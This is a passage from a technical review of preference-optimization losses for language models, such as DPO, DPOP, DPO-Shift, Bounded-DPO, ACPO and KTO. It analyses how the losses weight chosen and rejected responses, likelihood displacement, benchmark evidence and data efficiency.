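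Razin and colleagues derive the same kind of spillover for one-token answers. The change in the probability of one prompt's chosen token includes a term for every other prompt, which grows with the similarity of the two prompts' hidden embeddings. If "No" is the chosen answer to one prompt and the rejected answer to a similar one, training on the second prompt lowers the probability of "No" for both. Their analysis shows that other pairs can lower a chosen token's probability even without such a contradiction.

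A CHES score for a single pair is therefore of limited use to a developer. It measures overlap within that pair, but updates on other pairs can still lower the probability of the chosen response, even when the pair's score is low. Razin and colleagues' experiments on groups of 512 pairs did include this spillover, but the pairs within each group had similar scores.

### Better answers while chosen responses fall

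Displacement can occur even as a model's answers improve. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned Qwen1.5-1.8B on chosen responses from a dialogue dataset and then ran DPO for four epochs. The chosen responses lost probability during DPO. Ren and Sutherland then compared the model's answers to 1,000 test questions from before and after DPO. The post-DPO answers won 67% of the time with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge and 64% with Claude 3 Haiku.

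Displacement didn't prevent the gain, but the comparison cannot show whether it contributed. The true win rates may also be somewhat lower, because Ren and Sutherland left out degenerate responses, such as those that repeat a phrase. Squeezing would be expected to cause these failures.

They also tried to reduce squeezing by fine-tuning on both the chosen and rejected responses before DPO. This makes the rejected responses more likely, so DPO no longer pushes down on text that already has low probability. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than the standard one, winning about 47% of comparisons. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge and 60% with Claude. The tracked responses lost probability more slowly, and the model's top choices became less dominant.

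This is the best evidence that squeezing itself makes answers worse, but the new procedure also gave the model twice as many examples during fine-tuning. A fairer control would have added the same number of other reasonable answers.

### What larger models and datasets might change

None of these experiments used a model with more than 8 billion parameters. The token-level explanation depends on how a model arranges its embeddings, which varies even among the small models. Training OLMo to prefer "No" over "Never" shifted probability to "Yes" in every stable run, but in Gemma, tokens with the opposite meaning were among those that gained the most probability in only a few runs. Results from either model provide little basis for predicting how a much larger one would behave.

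One-token answers also make it unusually easy to see where the probability goes. "Yes" and "No" are opposites, and anyone can label a refusal. When a long answer loses probability, that probability spreads over an enormous number of other answers, most of which nobody will ever sample. Razin and colleagues have a formula for how fast any given response gains probability, but they say it is difficult to use for predicting what kinds of responses will gain in general. They take DPO's success on general instruction following as a sign that displacement there is often benign, and they do not claim that catastrophic displacement is universal.

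*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends Ren and Sutherland's approach to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method in which the model trains on its own newly generated answers. Like the CHES analysis, it makes the simplifying assumption that hidden embeddings move freely. It uses this assumption to score individual tokens and identify harmful ones before each update. Scoring tokens could be more precise than discarding whole pairs, since two answers may conflict at only a few positions.

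## Controlled tests of losses that protect the chosen response

Filtering out pairs with high CHES scores can stop chosen responses from losing probability, but it discards most of the data. Most other remedies keep every pair and change the weights. Some raise the weight on the chosen response or lower the weight on the rejected one, and several from 2026 adjust the balance during training or weight each token separately. Most of these reweighting methods leave chosen responses more likely than DPO does, but the evidence that they improve the model's answers is weaker.

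### Adding an NLL term

The simplest remedy adds the supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen response to DPO:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$$

The chosen weight becomes $\beta\sigma(-\beta m) + \alpha$, and the rejected weight stays at $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$. The size of the change depends on whether the code sums the log-probability over tokens, as in this formula, or averages it. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's weight starts at 0.05. The table shows the effect of $\alpha = 0.2$ on a 200-token response.

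| NLL term | Added to chosen weight | Weight ratio at the start | Weight ratio when $\beta m = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed over tokens | 0.2 | 5 | 43 |
| Averaged over tokens | 0.001 | 1.02 | 1.21 |

The same coefficient can dominate the preference loss or hardly affect it, depending on whether the added loss is summed or averaged over tokens. In the earlier example with a safe interval of 1.2 to 1.875, the summed version overshoots the interval at the first step, so both responses gain probability. The averaged version enters the interval only when the pair is nearly learned. Averaging also favors short responses, because a 50-token response gets four times as much extra weight as a 200-token one.

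Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) object in *Rethinking DPO* that at common settings, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the NLL term is at least ten times as strong as DPO's push on the chosen response and pulls the model away from its reference. This is true when the NLL term is summed over tokens. When it is averaged over 200 tokens, a coefficient of 1 adds only 0.005 to the chosen response's weight, and the ratio of that weight to the rejected response's goes from 1.1 at the start to about 2 when $\beta m = 3$. A coefficient reported without the normalization is therefore a poor guide to how strong the NLL term was.

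### DPOP's penalty

DPOP (DPO-Positive), which Pal and colleagues proposed in *Smaug*, adds a penalty only when the chosen response has become less likely than under the reference model. Write $r_c$ and $r_r$ for the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, so that $m = r_c - r_r$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r_c - r_r - \lambda\max(0, -r_c)\,]\big)$$

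The weight ratio is 1 while the chosen response's probability is above its reference probability and $1+\lambda$ once it falls below. Cho and colleagues use $\lambda = 5$, following Pal and colleagues, so the ratio jumps from 1 to 6.

In the earlier pair, where the chosen response has fallen by 10 and the rejected one by 40, DPO gives each response a weight of 0.0047. DPOP gives the chosen response 0.53 and the rejected one 0.088. Its penalty makes the pair count as badly misordered, so DPOP also pushes the rejected response down almost 19 times as hard as DPO does.

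DPOP tends to hold the chosen response near its reference probability, because the extra weight disappears once that probability recovers. A toy experiment by Cho and colleagues is consistent with this. They trained a small network to choose among four responses to each of four prompts. DPOP kept the chosen responses from losing probability, but for one prompt the chosen response's probability barely moved from its reference value. As with DPO, some responses outside the training data gained probability instead.

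### Lowering the rejected weight

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected response's log-ratio by a number $f$ slightly below 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Shift}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r_c - f\,r_r\,]\big)$$

The weight ratio is $1/f$, which is only 1.05 at $f = 0.95$. The effect is larger than this suggests because, unlike DPO's loss, this one changes when both log-probabilities fall by the same amount. If both fall by 100 at $f = 0.95$, the term in brackets falls by $100(1-f) = 5$, so the loss rises. With $f$ above 1, a joint fall lowers the loss, and the formula sets no limit on the fall. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3-8B with $f = 1.05$, the model soon produced unreadable text. At $f = 0.99$, chosen responses became visibly more likely than under DPO, with almost no change in the margins.

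The DPO-Shift paper also compares one step of DPO-Shift with one step of DPO from the same model. DPO-Shift leaves the chosen response's log-probability higher by an amount proportional to $(1-f)\langle g_c, g_r\rangle$. A smoothed measure of how often the model ranks pairs correctly differs by an amount proportional to $(1-f)\big(\langle g_c, g_r\rangle - \lVert g_r\rVert^2\big)$. On UltraFeedback's test set, the first quantity was positive for 71.4% of pairs and the second was negative for 81.7%, so protecting the chosen response usually lowers ranking accuracy somewhat.

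Bounded-DPO, the method that Cho and colleagues propose, replaces the model's probability for the rejected response with a mixture of the model's and the reference model's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BDPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r_c - \log(\lambda e^{r_r} + 1 - \lambda)\,]\big)$$

The logarithm cannot fall below $\log(1-\lambda)$ however unlikely the rejected response becomes, which limits how much suppressing that response can reduce the loss. Cho and colleagues recommend $\lambda = 0.5$. The rejected weight is then $\sigma(r_r)$ times the chosen weight, the same factor that DIL-BCE applies to rejected responses. The chosen weight starts at 2 times the rejected weight and reaches 21 times when $r_r$ has fallen by 3. A hundred-token response falls that far if each token becomes 3% less probable, so Bounded-DPO almost stops suppressing most rejected responses early in training.

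Cho and colleagues prove that the chosen response keeps at least a fraction $1-\lambda$ of its reference probability, so at $\lambda = 0.5$ its log-probability can fall by at most 0.69. The proof assumes a dataset with only one pair, whose loss never rises. In ordinary training, updates for other pairs can raise a pair's loss, which breaks this assumption.

Gate-DPO, the method in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, multiplies $r_r$ by a gate that depends on how probable the rejected response is now:

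$$g = \sigma\big(50\,[\,s - 0.1\,]\big)$$

where $s$ is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities. The gate is almost exactly 1 at a typical token probability of 0.37, 0.5 at 0.10 and 0.08 at 0.05. Training treats it as a constant, so the gradient does not flow through it. The gate is meant to limit squeezing, which is worst when the rejected text is already improbable. Another version of the gate looks at the 10th percentile of the token probabilities, to catch responses with a few very improbable tokens.

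Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, instead recompute the multiplier from a target margin that grows with length. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r_c - \hat\alpha\,r_r\,]\big), \qquad \hat\alpha = \frac{\beta r_c - 0.1\,(\ell_c + \ell_r)}{\beta r_r}$$

with $\hat\alpha$ held between 0.3 and 0.95 in practice. Until the pair reaches its target, $\hat\alpha$ is meant to stay near 1, and afterwards it shrinks, which relaxes the push on the rejected response.

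Whether this relaxation can matter depends on response length. Whenever $\hat\alpha$ is strictly between its limits, substituting it into the loss makes the argument of $\sigma$ equal to the target. For two responses of 100 tokens each, the target is 20, and the factor shared by both weights is $\sigma(-20)$, about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. By then the pair no longer influences training, so relaxation has no effect. With long responses and a negative $r_r$, ACPO therefore behaves like DPO-Shift at $f = 0.95$. For responses with ten tokens in total, the target is 1 and the factor is 0.27, so gradual relaxation can matter.

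The formula gives a negative number when the model is more likely than the reference model to produce the rejected response and the chosen reward is below the target. The lower limit raises this number to 0.3, which weakens the push against the rejected response just when the model has moved toward it. Huang and colleagues discuss only the case where $r_r$ is negative.

The next table gives the weights that each loss assigns to the pair above, with $\beta = 0.1$ and a hundred tokens per response.

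| Loss | Setting | Chosen weight | Rejected weight | Weight ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | | 0.0047 | 0.0047 | 1 |
| DPOP | $\lambda = 5$ | 0.53 | 0.088 | 6 |
| DPO-Shift | $f = 0.95$ | 0.0057 | 0.0054 | 1.05 |
| DPO-Shift | $f = 0.5$ | 0.027 | 0.013 | 2 |
| Bounded-DPO | $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.072 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Gate-DPO | mean token probability | 0.0048 | 0.0048 | 1.00 |
| ACPO | | 0.0057 | 0.0054 | 1.05 |

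Bounded-DPO and Gate-DPO are both meant to stop excessive pressure on rejected responses, but they treat this pair in opposite ways. Bounded-DPO compares the whole response with the reference, where a fall of 40 is very large. Gate-DPO uses the average token's probability, which is still 0.25.

### What these losses do to probabilities

*Gradient-Gated DPO* compares several losses on Pythia-410M, trained on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue dataset. It measures unrelated responses as well as the chosen and rejected ones. Cal-DPO adds a term to the DPO loss that pulls the implicit rewards toward a fixed target.

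| Loss | Change in margin | Change in chosen | Change in unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

Gate-DPO reversed the fall in the log-probability of chosen responses and protected most of the unrelated text from a similar fall. But IPO stopped at the same margin, and its chosen responses fell by less than 1, so much of the benefit may come from separating the responses less, regardless of which pairs the gate acts on. A DPO run stopped at a margin of 8.5 would have helped test this. DPO-Shift barely helped, and its margin was slightly larger than DPO's, contrary to the predicted tradeoff.

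Huang and colleagues tracked the rewards in InternVL3-14B, a model that takes images as well as text. With DPO, the chosen responses' reward rose early and then fell to about +2, while ACPO held it near +10. The final margins were similar, at roughly 27 and 30. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward of +2 means the chosen responses' log-probability ended about 20 above its starting point, so DPO lost some of its early gains but caused no displacement over the whole run.

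DPO-Shift kept about half as much of the gain as ACPO did. The two losses are nearly the same for long responses, so the difference probably comes from short answers and from pairs whose rejected response gained probability early in training. The training data included many multiple-choice and text-recognition questions, which tend to have short answers.

### Adjusting the balance during training

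The losses above set the weights without measuring the gradients that cause displacement. Reward calibration, which Chen and colleagues base on the midpoint of the safe interval, measures the lengths of these gradients and adjusts the ratio of the weights accordingly. If $R$ is the original loss's ratio of chosen to rejected weight and $k$ is the length of the rejected gradient relative to the chosen one, the method multiplies the chosen weight by $\sqrt{k/R}$ and the rejected weight by $\sqrt{R/k}$. For DPO with $k = 1.5$, the factors are 1.22 and 0.82, which raises the ratio from 1 to 1.5. The loss value doesn't change, so developers can apply the method to almost any preference loss.

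Full gradients for every response would take a lot of computation, so Chen and colleagues compute gradients only for the output layer, or for the last adapter modules when they train a small set of added parameters. They also smooth $k$ and $R$ with a moving average over recent steps, so the correction depends more on typical pairs than on any single pair. This added about 0.4 hours to an 11-hour run on Mistral-7B.

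Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, aim to keep the combined probability of the two responses constant. They add a penalty

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_c) + \bar\pi_\theta(y_r)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c) + \bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)}\right)^2$$

where $\bar\pi(y)$ is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. For the pair above, the means go from 0.368 each to 0.333 and 0.247, so their sum drops from 0.736 to 0.579. The penalty then adds to the chosen weight and subtracts from the rejected weight. If the sum has risen, it does the reverse. An NLL term, by contrast, keeps raising the chosen response however likely it already is.

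The justification is loose, however. Im and colleagues argue that DPO neglects the normalizing constant, and that keeping the pair's total constant prevents unseen responses from gaining probability. That would follow if the total were a sum of the responses' true probabilities, but it is a sum of geometric means of token probabilities. These means don't add up to a fixed total over all responses, so keeping the pair's sum constant doesn't stop probability from moving to other responses.

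Token-level methods change the direction of the rejected gradient as well as its weight. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, start from the observation that a rejected answer usually contains a lot of correct text. A wrong solution to a math problem may have one bad step, but DPO penalizes all the steps. GAW-PO calculates a weight for each rejected token before training:

1. It computes the gradient of the token's log-probability, using a small adapter attached to the frozen model to keep the cost down.
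2. It takes the inner product of this gradient with the gradient of the paired chosen response, and with the average chosen gradient over the whole dataset.
3. It keeps the larger of the two as the token's score $s_t$. A high score means that penalizing the token would interfere with learning good answers.
4. It sets the token's weight to $\sigma(-s_t/\max|s|)$, where the maximum is over the tokens of the same response.

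Dutulescu and colleagues tested GAW-PO on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model with about 209,000 preference pairs. Across 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering, GAW-PO averaged 0.97 points more than DPO and 0.65 more than the best competing method. As $\beta$ decreased, DPO's scores fell sharply while GAW-PO's kept improving.

The formula keeps every rejected token's weight between 0.27 and 0.73, with 0.5 for a token whose gradient is unrelated to those of the chosen response. GAW-PO therefore also cuts the rejected weight roughly in half overall. Only a comparison with a uniform weight of about 0.5 can show how much of any improvement comes from the token scores and how much from the weaker negative gradient.

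### When the chosen response is worse than the model

All these remedies depend on the chosen response being worth protecting. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out that a preference label only records which of two answers is better. If a model usually writes answers worth 9 out of 10 and the dataset pairs answers worth 8 and 6, making the 8 more likely can make the model worse. About 80% of the chosen responses in UltraFeedback came from models that ranked below Llama-3-8B-Instruct in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers. A lower-ranked model can still write the better answer to a given prompt, so it is uncertain what share of the chosen responses are worse than Llama-3-8B-Instruct's own.

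They propose two losses for the two situations. APO-zero is for data better than the model, and APO-down for data worse than the model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(\beta r_c) + \sigma(\beta r_r), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(\beta r_c) - \sigma(\beta m)$$

APO-zero pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down, each with a weight that shrinks as that response's log-ratio moves away from zero. Apart from a constant, it is KTO on paired data with the reference point fixed at zero. APO-down pushes both responses down, the rejected one more than the chosen one. At the start of training, its weight on the chosen response is 0 because two terms cancel, and its weight on the rejected response is $\beta/4$. For the pair above, the weight on the chosen response is −0.015, so by design the loss makes that response even less likely.

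D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four datasets built from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts:

- **Off-policy judged pairs.** These are UltraFeedback's own answers and labels, mostly from weaker models.
- **On-policy judged pairs.** GPT-4 Turbo chose between two answers from the model being trained.
- **Revised answers.** GPT-4 Turbo improved the model's own answer with as few changes as possible, and the revision became the chosen response.
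- **A stronger model's answers.** GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen response from scratch, and the model's own answer became the rejected one.

Each run lasted 18 epochs. The table gives the average change in score over the 18 checkpoints on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. The model scored 41.45% before training. SFT here means further fine-tuning on the chosen responses only.

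| Data | SFT | DPO | Paired KTO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy judged | −1.63 | −0.74 | −2.89 | −1.99 | +0.64 |
| On-policy judged | −0.91 | +0.56 | −0.51 | +0.02 | +1.60 |
| Revised answers | −0.91 | −1.68 | +0.79 | +2.93 | −5.22 |
| Stronger model's answers | +0.49 | −6.94 | −5.21 | −2.72 | −12.51 |

The results in the first and third rows support the argument best. With off-policy answers from weaker models, the losses that raise the chosen response did worse than DPO, and APO-down did best. With revised answers, which should be better than the model's own, APO-zero did best and APO-down seriously harmed performance. The same losses did best on these two datasets in a second version of the benchmark. The revised pairs were also the most similar in wording, and DPO's equal weights should cause the most displacement in such pairs.

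The other rows fit less well. APO-zero should suit on-policy chosen responses, since they are slightly better than the model's average. APO-zero did produce the best single checkpoint, but APO-down averaged higher on both versions of the benchmark. When the chosen responses came from the stronger model, plain SFT beat every preference loss, even though those responses were clearly better than the model's own. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant differences between the two models' responses, which a model trained with a contrastive loss learns along with the useful ones.

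Paired KTO and APO-zero differ only in their reference point. Yet on the second version of the benchmark, with the stronger model's answers, KTO gained 0.50 points on average and APO-zero lost 12.02. This gap suggests that the runs were unstable. The largest reported gain, 7.65 points for APO-zero on revised answers, comes from the best of 18 checkpoints, chosen by its score on the same benchmark.

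### Does a higher chosen likelihood mean better answers?

DPO-Shift provides the most direct test because a single number, $f$, controls how likely the chosen responses become. Yang and colleagues trained two models on UltraFeedback with ten fixed values of $f$. Lower values made the chosen responses more likely. The table gives some of the resulting scores on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o graded the models' answers out of 10.

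| $f$ | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.118 | 6.150 |
| 0.8 | 6.731 | 6.869 |
| 0.9 | 6.738 | 6.725 |
| 0.95 | 6.444 | 6.875 |
| 1 (DPO) | 6.513 | 6.875 |

Both models scored lowest at $f = 0.5$, the setting that made the chosen responses most likely. At $f = 0.95$, the typical probability of a token in the chosen responses was 0.22, compared with 0.05 for DPO, but neither model scored higher than it did with DPO. Of the 16 settings, including schedules that changed $f$ during training, seven beat DPO on Llama and three on Qwen. The best of 16 runs will often beat a single DPO run by luck, so the evidence for an improvement is weak.

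Cho and colleagues ran a more extreme test, training Qwen2.5-0.5B for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback. DPO with an NLL term drove the probability of the chosen responses toward 100%, but when asked to solve $X^2 + 3 = 12$, the model wrote a long string of meaningless fractions. The DPO model kept repeating one line of algebra, and the DPOP model answered 0.8. Only the Bounded-DPO model reached 3 and −3, though it made a mistake on the way. The NLL model had memorized its training answers, so the high probability it gave them was not evidence of how well it would answer new prompts.

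Cho and colleagues found smaller differences in ordinary runs of one to three epochs. The table gives scores on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow explicit instructions, and on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with NLL term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPOP | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
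| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Bounded-DPO scored highest in all three columns. The NLL term improved instruction following but not mathematics. DPOP raised both of the small model's scores but slightly lowered the larger model's IFEval score. IFEval has 541 prompts, so a score near 73% has a standard error of about 2 points, which is larger than the gap between Bounded-DPO and DPO at 7 billion parameters. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once.

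Im and colleagues found that losses designed to raise the probability of the chosen response could seriously harm performance. They trained three models on UltraFeedback and measured how often a judge preferred the models' answers over GPT-4's on AlpacaEval 2, correcting for length. N-DPO is length-normalized DPO with their penalty.

| Method | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
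|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.17 | 18.84 | 4.50 |
| DPO | 23.66 | 21.72 | 8.96 |
| N-DPO | 25.48 | 24.97 | 9.88 |
| DPO with NLL term | 20.11 | 4.12 | 2.69 |
| DPOP | 18.22 | 15.92 | 4.42 |

N-DPO beat DPO on all three models. On Llama the relative gain was 15%, although the paper's abstract reports more than 20%. The NLL term and DPOP did worse than DPO on all three, and on Llama and OLMo they left the model worse than before training. For Llama, this fits the warning about protecting chosen responses that weaker models wrote.

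The NLL results may reflect poor tuning more than the method itself, however. DPO with an NLL term is almost the same as DPO when the term's coefficient is small enough, so a thorough search over coefficients should have found a setting that scored close to DPO, not 17 points below it. After training with the NLL term, Llama's implicit reward ranked only 38% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly, which is worse than chance and suggests that the term had outweighed the preference loss. The same method gave Mistral the best average on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests, 3.9 points above the untrained model, while DPO lowered the average by 2.8 points. Imitating the chosen responses may preserve general knowledge even when it doesn't improve writing.

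Im and colleagues also suggest how answers can improve while chosen responses lose probability. They measured how much each token's log-probability changed after training Llama with DPO. Most changes were between −2.5 and +2.5, but the largest fall within a response was typically around 10. A few outlier tokens can therefore account for much of a response's lost probability while the model's predictions elsewhere barely change. The researchers associate this pattern with over-optimization, in which the model keeps improving its implicit reward without a matching gain in quality. If the model rarely produced the outlier tokens before training, making them less likely would hardly affect the answers it generates.

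Reward calibration produced the largest gain of any remedy, but mostly because the DPO baseline had failed. Chen and colleagues report that on Mistral-7B, calibration raised DPO's average over six benchmarks by 12.18 points, from 24.26 to 36.44. Nearly all of this gain came from three multiple-choice benchmarks. On the science test ARC, calibration raised the score from 22.70, about what guessing would give, to 60.92. On GSM8K, the DPO model had scored 37.60, similar to the models that had not failed, and calibration added only 0.61.

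A model that had lost its general abilities would be unlikely to solve math problems normally, so the evaluation may have been faulty. DDRO without calibration also had exactly the same scores as DPO on the three multiple-choice benchmarks, which could be another sign of a fault. Calibrated DPO matched SimPO, which averaged 36.36 without calibration.

On Qwen2.5-7B, where DPO had not collapsed, calibration raised DPO's score by 0.48 points. Scores for the other losses changed by −0.05 to +1.33 points, and two of the six benchmarks had standard errors of about 3 points. The Pythia-2.8B results are stronger evidence, since a judge preferred the calibrated DPO model's open-ended answers 70.56% of the time. Overall, the method looks useful for preventing collapse, but it seems to make little difference when training is already going well.

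The results on images are more favorable to protecting the chosen response. Huang and colleagues argue that when a correct description loses probability, the model falls back on what usually appears in text and invents objects. On POPE, which tests for invented objects, InternVL3-14B scored 88.48 before training, 86.89 after DPO and 89.22 after ACPO. Setting ACPO's multiplier to 1 brought the score back to 86.89. GPT-4o wrote many of the chosen captions while seeing the full image, whereas the model itself wrote the rejected ones, often with the image removed partway through. The chosen captions are therefore probably better than the model's usual output, and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues would also recommend raising the chosen response's probability in that case.

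### Baselines, judges and model size

Changing how a loss weights examples also changes the size of each update, so a learning rate that suits DPO may not suit a variant. Chen and colleagues used the same learning rate for every loss on a given model, while Cho and colleagues reported each loss at its best combination of learning rate and number of epochs. Tuning each loss separately is fairer if every loss gets the same search, but choosing settings by their scores on the final benchmark inflates all the reported scores. Yang and colleagues compared DPO-Shift only with DPO.

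In the head-to-head comparisons by Yang and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues, the judge model was given the dataset's chosen response as a reference and favored answers close to it. This gives an advantage to losses that make the chosen response more likely, whether or not the trained model's answers are more useful. *Gradient-Gated DPO* reports that its gated losses won between 52.0% and 68.7% of the time in all 32 comparisons, but these used only 30 prompts, so the same few prompts could have skewed many of the results.

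The largest model in any of these tests had 14 billion parameters, and displacement varied a lot even among the smaller models. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, DPO training on the dialogue data lowered the log-probability of chosen responses by 11.90 in Pythia-410M and 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B, but by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B. On UltraFeedback, plain DPO raised the log-probability of LLaMA-7B's chosen responses by 1.13, so there was no displacement for a new loss to prevent.

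## Data efficiency: weight sweeps, imbalance and removed examples

Researchers can mean any of three things when they call a preference loss data-efficient. The model may need fewer labels to reach the same quality. Each label may cost less to collect, as when a thumbs-up replaces a comparison between two answers. Or the model may need fewer good answers, as long as it has plenty of bad ones. A method can have one of these advantages without the others. For example, 1,000 preference pairs contain 2,000 answers, and removing 90% of the good ones leaves 1,100, which reduces the number of labeled answers by only 45%.

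Labels cost most in specialist fields. In *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) put the price of an expert comparison at \$10 to \$30, so 6,000 pairs would cost \$60,000 to \$180,000.

### KTO against DPO on the same answers

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO and DPO on seven models, from Pythia-1.4B to Llama-30B, using a mixture of three human-feedback datasets. They trained DPO on pairs of answers and KTO on the same answers split into single labeled examples. They then used GPT-4 to judge each model's answers against those that SFT would have used as targets.

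After SFT, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without SFT, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The four Pythia models showed no significant difference. Much of the Llama gap probably comes from DPO failing without SFT, since its answers became far longer and sometimes included whole invented conversations. KTO kept answers at about their original length. The two larger Llama models did about as well with KTO alone as with SFT followed by KTO. Skipping SFT saves a training stage but few labels, because the SFT answers were a subset of the chosen responses.

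Every method used DPO's default learning rate. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO's best rate is usually two to ten times DPO's, so the shared rate probably lowered KTO's performance. But DPO may not have performed its best either, because they took its learning rate and optimizer from the original DPO paper.

Zephyr-β-SFT, a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, showed the largest differences after one epoch of training on UltraFeedback. BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and TydiQA tests question answering in many languages.

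| Training | GSM8K | BBH | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 11.6 |

KTO scored 13.5 points higher than DPO on school math but 5.3 points lower on TydiQA. DPO's scores stayed close to the starting model's on all four tests, which could mean that one epoch at this learning rate was too little training for it.

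### One answer per prompt

The last row of the table reports a test of whether KTO depends on having both answers in a pair. Ethayarajh and colleagues kept only one of the two answers for each prompt, which halved the data. KTO's scores fell by about three points on GSM8K and BBH but stayed well above DPO's.

They repeated the test with Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations written by volunteers, where keeping one answer per prompt removed 72% of the data. GPT-4 preferred the answers of the KTO model trained on the remaining data to the dataset's own 63.1% of the time, compared with 65.2% for KTO on all the data and 60.0% for DPO. Each figure has a 90% confidence interval of nearly 4 points either way, so these differences could be due to chance. With human judges, the rates were 72.9% for full-data KTO and 62.1% for DPO over 214 comparisons each, a statistically significant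 difference.

These runs support the claim that KTO needs fewer answers. They are weaker evidence that it works with cheaper labels, because their labels came from preference pairs, which cost more to collect. A thumbs-up from someone who has seen only one answer may be less reliable, and the experiment didn't use such labels.

### Removing the good answers

To test imbalance, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded growing shares of the desirable examples before training Llama-7B and kept all the undesirable ones. Discarding 90% left one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones. They set $\lambda_U = 1$ and $\lambda_D = 13.33$, which made the weighted ratio of desirable to undesirable examples 1.33. The model still outperformed one trained with DPO on all the pairs.

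The result shows that Llama-7B could do without most of the good answers, but not that bad answers took their place, since the good ones may have been redundant. A run with 10% of both kinds would distinguish these explanations. If it did equally well, redundancy in the dataset would explain why less data was enough. DPO was also fairly easy to match at this size, because in the same paper's earlier comparison, preference training added virtually nothing to SFT for models of up to 7 billion parameters.

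When all the undesirable examples are removed, KTO behaves much like SFT if $\beta$ is small. With $\beta = 0.01$, KTO averaged 29.6 over six benchmarks, and SFT averaged 29.7. This is expected, because a small $\beta$ keeps KTO's weights nearly constant, like SFT's. With $\beta = 0.1$, KTO averaged 31.1.

### The sweep over $\lambda_D$

On balanced data with $\lambda_U = 1$, $\lambda_D$ equals the ratio of the desirable examples' total weight to the undesirable examples' total weight at the start of training. Ethayarajh and colleagues tried five values of $\lambda_D$ on Zephyr, with $\beta = 0.1$.

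| $\lambda_D$ | GSM8K | BBH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47.0 | 30.5 | 32.2 |
| 0.75 | 52.0 | 50.6 | 30.3 |
| 1 | 53.5 | 52.6 | 30.9 |
| 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 | 32.8 |
| 2 | 43.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |

Equal weights gave the best scores on both reasoning benchmarks, GSM8K and BBH, and doubling or halving $\lambda_D$ lowered both. The GSM8K score fell more when good examples got double weight, while the BBH score fell more when they got half. The HumanEval score was highest at $\lambda_D = 1.33$ and lowest at $\lambda_D = 0.75$. The sweep therefore supports equal weights as a default for balanced data and gives little support to the idea that good examples deserve more weight.

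A value of 1.33 lowered BBH by 7 points, even though it lies inside the recommended range of 1 to 1.5. Matching human loss aversion would put $\lambda_D$ at about 0.44, close to the lowest value in the table, where BBH fell nearly 16 points below the starting model.

Small differences in the table mean little. Every GSM8K score is a multiple of 0.5, which suggests that the test used 200 questions rather than the full 1,319. If so, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and only three questions separate 52.0 from 53.5. The drop from 53.5 to 43.0 is 21 questions and is more likely to be real. The table reports one run per setting, so it doesn't show how much the scores vary between runs.

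The best value also depends on the rest of the setup. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 with equal weights lowered the GSM8K score by 8.5 points, almost as much as doubling $\lambda_D$ did. In a version of KTO without a reference model, $\lambda_D = 1.75$ worked better than 1.5 or 2. The sweep used DPO's learning rate, and the balance set by the two constants would shift sooner at KTO's higher recommended rate. Models have changed since 2024, and one that already does well on school math might respond differently.

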